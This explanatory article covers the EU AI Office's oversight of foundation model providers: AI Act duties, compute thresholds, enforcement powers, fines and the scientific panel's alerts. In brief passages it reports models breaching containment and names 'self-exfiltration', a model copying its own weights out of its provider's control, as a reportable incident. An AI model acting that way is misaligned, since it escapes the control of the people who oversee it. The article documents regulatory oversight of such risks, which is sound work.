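# Statutory AI offices and the oversight of foundation model providers

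## What is a statutory AI office, and which companies does it oversee?

A statutory AI office is a public authority with legal power over the companies that build foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, that learns from a huge amount of text, images or other data and can do many different tasks. The European Union's AI Office has the widest powers of any such body. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises model companies under the 2024 AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have narrower laws.

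The AI Act's term for a foundation model is "general-purpose AI model". The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface.

### Why the law reaches the model itself

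Most of the AI Act concerns finished systems and sorts them by use. A hiring tool carries heavy duties, and a spam filter carries almost none. Sorting by use works badly for a model that thousands of companies can build into their products. A firm that builds hospital software on another company's model cannot see how the provider trained it or where it tends to fail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this as one reason for putting duties on the provider. It also cites copyright, since providers train on vast amounts of material that may belong to others, and systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk that the most capable general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm across the EU market.

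It is also much easier for an office to keep track of the few companies at the top than of everyone who builds on their models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counted only "a handful of companies" making models with systemic risk, and put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros.

### Powers, and when they began

Some governments have instead set up institutes that test models by agreement, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. Developers can refuse to share a model with these institutes or set terms for sharing it. The AI Office was in a similar position for its first years. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office could only engage with providers informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. It can now demand documents,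 test a model, have it taken off the market and seek fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover.

A cooperative provider may notice little change day to day. The office still regards technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, but may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Refusing to cooperate therefore has more serious consequences than before.

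These powers belong to the Commission, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the office in the Commission's digital policy department, under that department's annual management plan. The office develops methods for evaluating models, looks into possible breaches and helps prepare the Commission's decisions. The 2024 decision also requires it to support the roll-out of trustworthy AI and the EU's competitiveness.

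The office existed before the law it enforces. The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | The decision setting up the AI Office takes effect |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
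| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For a year, nobody could enforce providers' duties, although they were already law. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission said that the duties bound providers from August 2025 and warned that it would fine anyone who was not fully compliant a year later. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

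The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but kept the dates for general-purpose models. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the enforcement powers began. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

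The August 2027 deadline can apply even to some releases made after August 2025. The European Commission counts everything a provider makes from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities) as a single model, however many product names the provider uses. A release in late 2026 could therefore descend from a model that was on the market before August 2025, and its provider would have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that this can happen and adds that telling a new model from an old one may require technical details that are not public. Outsiders will therefore often be unable to say which deadline applies.

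### The duties

*Article 53* of the Act binds every provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, which includes the 2026 amendments, a provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that want to build on the model separate documentation so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting notices by which rights holders opt out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training data, following a template from the AI Office.

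An open-source provider is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases its model under a free licence and publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), the architecture and information on the model's use. It must still have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, because open weights do not show what the model was trained on. The exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk.

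Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on against theft and intrusion. The Commission interprets "serious incident" to include cyberattacks on the provider and "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own weights out of the provider's control. Help Net Security lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks that providers must address.

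Article 55 leaves routine testing to the provider. The office judges whether the provider has done it properly, and can run its own tests if it has doubts. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, so a provider must be assessing risks well before anyone outside the company can use the model.

### Which models and companies count

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. These qualities are hard to measure, so the Commission uses training compute as a proxy, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training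 a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute.

The test is only indicative. A model that does nothing but transcribe speech doesn't meet the definition even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it is not general. A smaller model can qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. *Article 51* in the European Commission's text presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk. The 2026 amendments did not change this figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts.

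A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their compute long in advance, so the notice will often be due before training ends. *Article 52* in the European Commission's text lets the provider attach arguments that its model does not belong in the class, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards have already dealt with the risk, because the Commission assesses the model without them. It can argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones, which has probably become easier over time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises every year while the 10^25 threshold stays the same. A company whose model has just crossed the threshold but is far behind the leaders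 therefore has a reasonable case for exemption.

A company that offers a model in the EU is a provider wherever it is based, though an American or Chinese company must normally appoint a representative in the EU. Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as was used to train the original, which few do today.

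The European Commission treats a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market at least when that use is essential to a service for others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. The Act does not cover models made and used solely for scientific research and development. Whether it covers a lab's unreleased model therefore depends on what the lab does with it.

### A worked example

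Take a model with 400 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a part of a word). The guidelines offer a standard approximation for large language models of the "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way such models learn. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. So:

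C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the provider must notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55. It is well below the 10^26 operations at which the US state laws begin to apply, so this model alone would not bring its developer under them. With the same number of parameters, a model would reach the EU threshold at about 4 trillion training tokens and the US threshold at about 42 trillion.

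The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, which here gives a range of about 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25. The answer is the same across that range, but for a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25, it would differ between the low and high ends.

Providers can also calculate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the guidelines use an assumed peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, the model in the example would need about 20 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 20,000 chips.

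The formula covers only the training tokens, so the legal figure can be higher. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training text that another model has written), even samples that the provider discards. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count.

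When a provider uses distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the compute that went into the larger "parent" model does not count toward the 10^25 threshold. A distilled model can therefore have much of its parent's ability and still fall below the threshold. The presumption would not apply to such a model, so the Commission would have to find it and designate it.

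### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 set out duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice turns them into concrete steps. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

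Signing the code is voluntary. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission's current list has 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed at all. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

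A signatory gets a known route to compliance and less paperwork. For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency has ended, but Christoph writes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

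Providers that sign a code are still subject to enforcement. Under Article 53, they can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, and only that formal technical standard creates a legal presumption that a provider complies. The AI Office also monitors whether signatories keep their commitments. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties under the Act as Google or OpenAI, but must persuade the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate.

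## What can the EU AI Office demand of a model provider?

Christoph describes the AI Office's powers over model providers as a sequence that escalates from requests for information to evaluations and then to measures against the model. Most cases would probably follow this order, although the law lets the Commission skip steps.

| Power | When it applies | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Commission |
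| Structured dialogue (Articles 91–93) | Optional, before a request for information, access or measures | AI Office |
| Official evaluation (Article 92) | Requested information was insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board; the Commission requests access and appoints any outside experts |
| Requested measures (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate"; measures to reduce a systemic risk also need an evaluation | Commission |
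| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The provider of a systemic-risk model offers them in a structured dialogue | Commission |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently | Commission |

The AI Office talks to providers and tests their models, and the Commission takes the formal steps against a provider. The two roles are not fully separate, because the office acts on the Commission's behalf. *Article 89*, a page in the online edition of the Act maintained by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, includes a definition that makes every reference to the office a reference to the Commission. A provider that gets a letter from the AI Office is therefore dealing with the Commission.

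### How a case starts

The office can monitor any provider without first receiving a complaint. Providers of systemic-risk models must send it their serious incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission. An honest incident report can lead to a case against the provider that submitted it.

Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model, have a legal right to complain. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complainant must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and why it believes the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. The Future of Life Institute considers these companies unusually well placed to spot a breach, because they hold the documentation that the provider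 had to give them and know the model better than most people. But they also depend on the company they would be accusing. Although the Commission promises confidentiality, complainants must identify themselves to it, and a small firm might well decide not to complain.

Insiders can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool that the office launched in late November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Through a secure inbox, the office can ask follow-up questions without learning the person's identity. For the first eight months, anonymity was most of the protection insiders had. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, legal protection against retaliation applied only from August 2026, although Karl Koch, founder of an initiative for AI whistleblowers, argued that existing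 product safety rules might cover some reports.

Ordinary users have the weakest route. The office's general complaints tool covers AI systems but, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, not the duties of model providers. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a user could instead complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. That authority could then ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where the authority's own work requires this. The institute accepts that nobody has yet confirmed this reading in practice. The EU's scientific panel can also send the office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a model.

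According to the legal news service Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the office the factual basis for an inquiry, which would normally begin with questions to the provider. A complaint does not itself establish a breach.

### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's text, the Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach, so it can send a request to one company or similar requests to dozens. The first requests went out on 29 August 2026.

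Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Failing to reply can also lead to a fine. A provider may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural details. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. Providers must reply digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. The Commission treats files that are unusable or contain malware as not received, but it must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. Where a provider shares information in real time through an API (an interface that lets one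 program exchange data with another), the Commission decides how and for how long. This could help the Commission follow a model after release, when a document written months earlier may describe it poorly.

EU law sometimes distinguishes a simple request from a request made by decision. The recipient of a simple request may decline to answer, but risks a fine for an incorrect or misleading reply. A request made by decision is compulsory, and an incomplete reply can also lead to a fine. For the AI Office, this distinction exists only when it investigates AI systems, under powers it gained in 2026. For models, Article 91 has only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply" the information.

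When the office makes a request about an AI system by decision, it must tell the company that it can have the decision reviewed in court. Article 91 requires no such notice for requests to model providers, which leaves some doubt about whether a provider could challenge a request before the Commission fined it for refusing.

### Structured dialogue and official evaluation

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, model access or measures, but the provider cannot insist on one. Before a request for access, the dialogue covers the provider's internal testing of the model, its safeguards and its other steps to reduce systemic risk. A good explanation might spare the provider an evaluation. The invitation to talk restarts the time limit for a fine, even if the dialogue resolves nothing.

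An official evaluation is a test of the model by the office or by experts that the Commission appoints. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows one in two situations. The office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if it has first requested information under Article 91 and what it received is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risk, without requesting information first or suspecting a breach. The Act mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a particular reason to do this, but does not require one.

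Before evaluating a model, the office must consult the AI Board but does not need its agreement. The Commission's request for access must state its purpose and, unlike a request under Article 91, the reasons for it. Access can range from prompting the model to reading its source code and weights. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it without proving any fault in the model. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

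### Measures and commitments

*Article 93* in the European Commission's text lets the Commission request measures where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the duties of all providers and the rules on appointing an EU representative. It can require steps to reduce a systemic risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

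The Commission's power to order compliance under Article 93 does not explicitly cover Article 55, which contains the heavier duties for systemic-risk models. If a provider skipped adversarial testing, a literal reading of Article 93 would not let the Commission order it to comply with Article 55. The Commission could instead fine the provider for the breach, or have the office test the model and then require mitigation if the results were bad enough.

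Withdrawal and recall have fewer written conditions than mitigation, even though they are much more drastic. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to take a model off the market without first evaluating it or proving a breach. The main limits on this power are the requirement that the measure be "necessary and appropriate" and the provider's right to be heard. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* notes that this right applies before a measure is taken, except in an emergency.

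The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that refuses can be fined. The Future of Life Institute points out that Article 93 has no explicit duty to comply, but derives one from the general duty to cooperate in Article 53. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* that corrective orders would probably outnumber large fines in the first year, and that having to stop using a system could do more damage than a one-off penalty.

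A provider whose model carries systemic risk can sometimes avoid an order by committing to mitigation measures during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law.

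By accepting commitments, the Commission gets changes sooner and the provider avoids a ruling against it. But other providers learn less about what the Act requires, because nobody has decided whether there was a breach. Christoph thinks that firm commitments early on would show that the system can work without years of litigation, while vague ones would suggest to providers that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

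The consequences of breaking a binding commitment are less clear. The Commission can reopen the case, as it can if the provider gave misleading information or the systemic risks have changed significantly. But Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine. To fine the provider, the Commission would have to rely on the underlying breach or argue that a binding commitment is a measure it requested.

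### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider on any of four grounds under *Article 101* in the European Commission's text: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a requested measure, and failing to give access for an evaluation. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The cap is the same for all four:

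Maximum fine = the larger of 3% × T and €15 million

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €30 billion, the cap is €900 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €200 million could face a fine of up to 7.5% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. The 2026 amendments softened the equivalent rule for AI systems, where companies slightly above the EU's definition of a medium-sized business now face the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, but made no such change to Article 101.

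The law firm Freshfields reads the cap on fines as 3% of the whole group's turnover, which would make it much higher for an AI lab inside a bigger company. Christoph puts the cap for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

Christoph's article, published by Lawfare, gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that refuse information or access. Article 101 contains no such tier. The same figures appear in Article 99(5), which penalises false information about AI systems, so Christoph may have taken them from there. For the company with €30 billion in turnover, the cap for a refusal is €900 million, not €300 million. If the cap on refusals were lower, a provider that had committed a serious breach could save money by withholding the evidence.

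The scope of the "relevant provisions" is debatable. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that they include procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission when a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk. On that reading, a provider could be liable for failing to notify the Commission about a model even if it had tested the model properly.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also take account of commitments, including any a provider made by signing the Code of Practice. Where Article 101 lists these factors, it also mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but its opening paragraph gives the Commission the power only to impose fines.

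### The provider's rights

Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can question a provider, request information, test its model and request measures under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, excluding annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Three weeks is a short time to answer a technical case about how a company tested a frontier model, but the provider can ask for an extension.

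Once it has the findings, the provider can ask to see the file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Normally only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named in advance by the provider can read the unredacted file, and they may not show it to the company. The provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may therefore be unable to read part of the evidence. Neither the provider nor its outside advisers can see internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel, unless the Commission needs to disclose information to prove a breach.

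The Commission can ask a company that supplied a document to mark the confidential parts, justify each claim and produce a redacted copy. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. When the Commission rejects a claim, it must give the company a week to object. It can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

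The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, or five years from the end of the breach if it is a continuing one. Each step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. If a provider failed to publish a summary of its training data until 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032 to fine it. A request for information in June 2030 would restart the period, which would then run until June 2035. Later steps could extend it further, but only to March 2037. The period pauses while a challenge to the Commission's decision is before the EU's Court of Justice. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it.

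The Court can cancel or reduce a fine. It can also increase it, so an appeal carries some risk.

These rules on preliminary findings and access to the file apply to fines. A provider asked to take a measure has only the more general right to be heard. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings.

### What the 2026 amendments added

Many model providers also sell finished products, such as chatbots, which the law treats as AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the AI Office the only supervisor of two kinds of AI system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same group. A developer that puts its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries therefore still answers to the office for both. The second is a system that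 is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models it runs on. If an unrelated company builds a hospital chatbot on one of those models, a national authority will normally supervise it. National authorities also supervise certain systems even when the same company makes the system and the model, including those in critical infrastructure, in the courts and in products covered by EU safety law.

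The office has stronger powers to investigate these systems than to investigate models. Articles 91 to 93 give it no right to inspect a model provider's premises. When investigating these systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. A national judge may have to authorise the inspection, but cannot review whether it is necessary. The office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company delays submitting to an inspection or carrying out an order. If it finds a breach, it can also recover the costs of its work.

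The two sets of powers could overlap when a company makes both a model and a chatbot. The office may use what it learns from investigating an AI system only for the purposes of the AI Act, but that Act also contains the duties of model providers, so the wording seems to let the office use documents from a chatbot inspection in a case about the underlying model. A provider would probably object that the office was evading the limits on its powers over models, and the amendments do not settle the question. In any case, the right of entry covers only premises in the EU, and many leading developers do most of their work elsewhere.

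The office cannot yet enforce all the rules for AI systems, because the amendments postponed those for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), since August 2026 the office has enforced the bans on harmful practices and the duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI. On 2 December 2026, a further ban took effect on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards.

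## What can the scientific panel set in motion?

The AI Office can look into a model on its own initiative, but a scientific panel of outside experts can also formally press it to do so. Article 68 of the AI Act created the panel to advise the office on general-purpose models and warn it about dangerous ones. If a majority of its members vote to issue a qualified alert about a model, the office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The office may decline, and the panel itself cannot test models or give orders to providers.

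### Who sits on the panel

The Commission called for applications in June 2025 and announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedures and caps its size at 60. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of the other European Economic Area countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The Commission must appoint between one and three people from each of these countries, as long as qualified candidates apply and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. On the Commission's current list, all 27 EU countries have at least one member. Eleven members come from countries outside the Economic Area, including Canada, China and the United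 States, and the maximum is 12.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight fields. The fields include model evaluation, cyber offence, the security of model weights and the measurement of training compute. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Most are academics, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

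### What the panel does

Much of the panel's work is ordinary scientific advice. The panel helps the office develop benchmarks and other methods for evaluating models, and advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. Its advice on classification could matter most for models just below the compute threshold, which the Commission has to judge case by case.

National authorities can also ask for the panel's help in overseeing AI systems. These requests go through the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether the help is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the panel's capacity. If it refuses, it must tell the authority why. The panel can also support cross-border investigations and help the office when one country disputes another's action against an AI system.

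For a given task, the Commission may, after consulting the chair, appoint one member as rapporteur to lead the work, along with two contributors, so the full panel does not work on every task. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's secretariat.

The Advisory Forum is one of two other bodies that advise on the Act. The Commission appointed it on the same day as the panel. It has 174 members, according to eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*. They include companies, civil society groups, academics, EU agencies and standards bodies. The members have elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Panel members, by contrast, serve in a personal capacity.

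The AI Board represents the member states. Its chair has come from the country holding the EU Council's presidency, most recently Ireland, but the board will now elect its chair for a two-year term, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

| Body | Members | Main subject | Role in a case about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | General-purpose models and their risks | Can issue a qualified alert and ask for information from a provider |
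| Advisory Forum | 174 members from industry, civil society, academia and public bodies | Standards and practical problems in applying the Act | General advice only |
| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | How countries apply the Act | The office must inform it before acting on an alert, and consult it before an official evaluation |

### How a qualified alert works

The panel can issue an alert on either of two grounds under the European Commission's *Article 90*. The first is that a general-purpose model of any size poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The second is that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, whether or not anyone has shown that it is dangerous. The panel could use the second ground if a provider failed to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, or if a capable distilled model fell below it.

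In both cases the panel needs only "reason to suspect", not proof. Members can start preparing an alert at any time without the Commission's permission. They can draw on published research and on information they have gathered themselves. If at least three members want a hearing with outside witnesses, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one.

A qualified alert must contain:

- a point of contact at the model's provider
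- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information the panel considers relevant

The panel then votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means 31 votes on a full panel of 60, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure may make a majority easier to reach with a silence procedure, in which members who raise no objection by a deadline count as agreeing.

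The draft regulation required a qualified majority of the panel to issue an alert. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) argued that this was unnecessarily strict, because an alert does not automatically place a model in the systemic-risk class. It also warned that the requirement could lead to deadlock while models were developing quickly. The Commission adopted a simple majority in the final version. It still wanted at least a majority to agree because of what an alert could mean for the provider.

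Once the panel has sent the alert through a secure channel, the AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete version to decide what to do. It can ask for more information at any point before then, and the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. If the office received an alert on 1 March 2027, it would have until 15 March. If it asked for more information on 12 March and the panel supplied it on 26 March, the new deadline would be 9 April. The regulation does not limit how often the office can ask.

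The office must close the alert if it decides not to use its powers, and it must inform the AI Board before acting. The Commission can then request information from the provider, have the model evaluated, request measures, or designate the model as carrying systemic risk. The secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on any measures. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an official evaluation on its behalf.

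Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it alone decides whether to act. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, likewise notes that the panel can raise a concern, but only the Commission can compel a provider to give access to its model.

An alert from the scientific panel adds little to the Commission's legal powers, since the Commission can already request information and have a systemic-risk model evaluated without one. The effect is less clear for other models, which the AI Office can normally evaluate only after an insufficient reply to a request for information. Article 90 lets the Commission use its powers to assess an alert, but doesn't say whether that condition still applies. It would be safer to request the information first, or to designate the model as posing systemic risk.

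### Getting information from a provider

To get documents from a provider, the panel has to ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand them. Only the rapporteur for a task can make the request, and at least a third of the members must authorise it, which is 20 on a full panel.

The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information, and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. As with an alert, it can ask for more details first, which delays the deadline. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it finds the request justified, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, but the regulation does not expressly require it to. Any request the Commission then sends is an ordinary one under Article 91.

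Only the rapporteur and contributors can read what the provider sends, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how the team will keep it confidential. The office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

These limits protect providers, whose technical documents could be valuable to competitors. But an alert needs 31 votes, and normally only three members would have read the provider's documents. The other 28 would have to rely on those three members' account of the evidence, or on what they knew from elsewhere.

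The need for a rapporteur could also be an obstacle. Members can start work on an alert by themselves, but the Commission appoints rapporteurs, and the regulation does not oblige it to appoint one for an alert it did not ask for. Without a rapporteur, the members preparing the alert could not formally request information from the provider.

### The first six months

The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. By then, the AI Office had also chosen panel member Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

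On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed recent incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. They also discussed monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, and recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then speed up the next round.

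As a result of the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates the requests to 6 November, four weeks after the meeting. The Commission describes the panel as contributing to the office's own requests and does not mention a rapporteur or a vote by a third of the members. The panel's first known influence on a case therefore seems to have come through informal cooperation.

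The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The office briefed members on its enforcement work and invited them to suggest topics. Almost six months after their appointment, members were still discussing the scope of their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The Commission has not announced any qualified alert, and its account of the November meeting does not mention one. An alert may still have been issued, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts.

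### How much pressure an alert can apply

The main case for letting an outside panel trigger action is that a regulator can have reasons to wait. The AI Office depends on providers' cooperation for much of its information, and may not want to damage that relationship over an uncertain risk. An alert obliges it to decide. It also creates a dated record of a reasoned warning, which could embarrass the office if it closed the alert and the model later caused harm.

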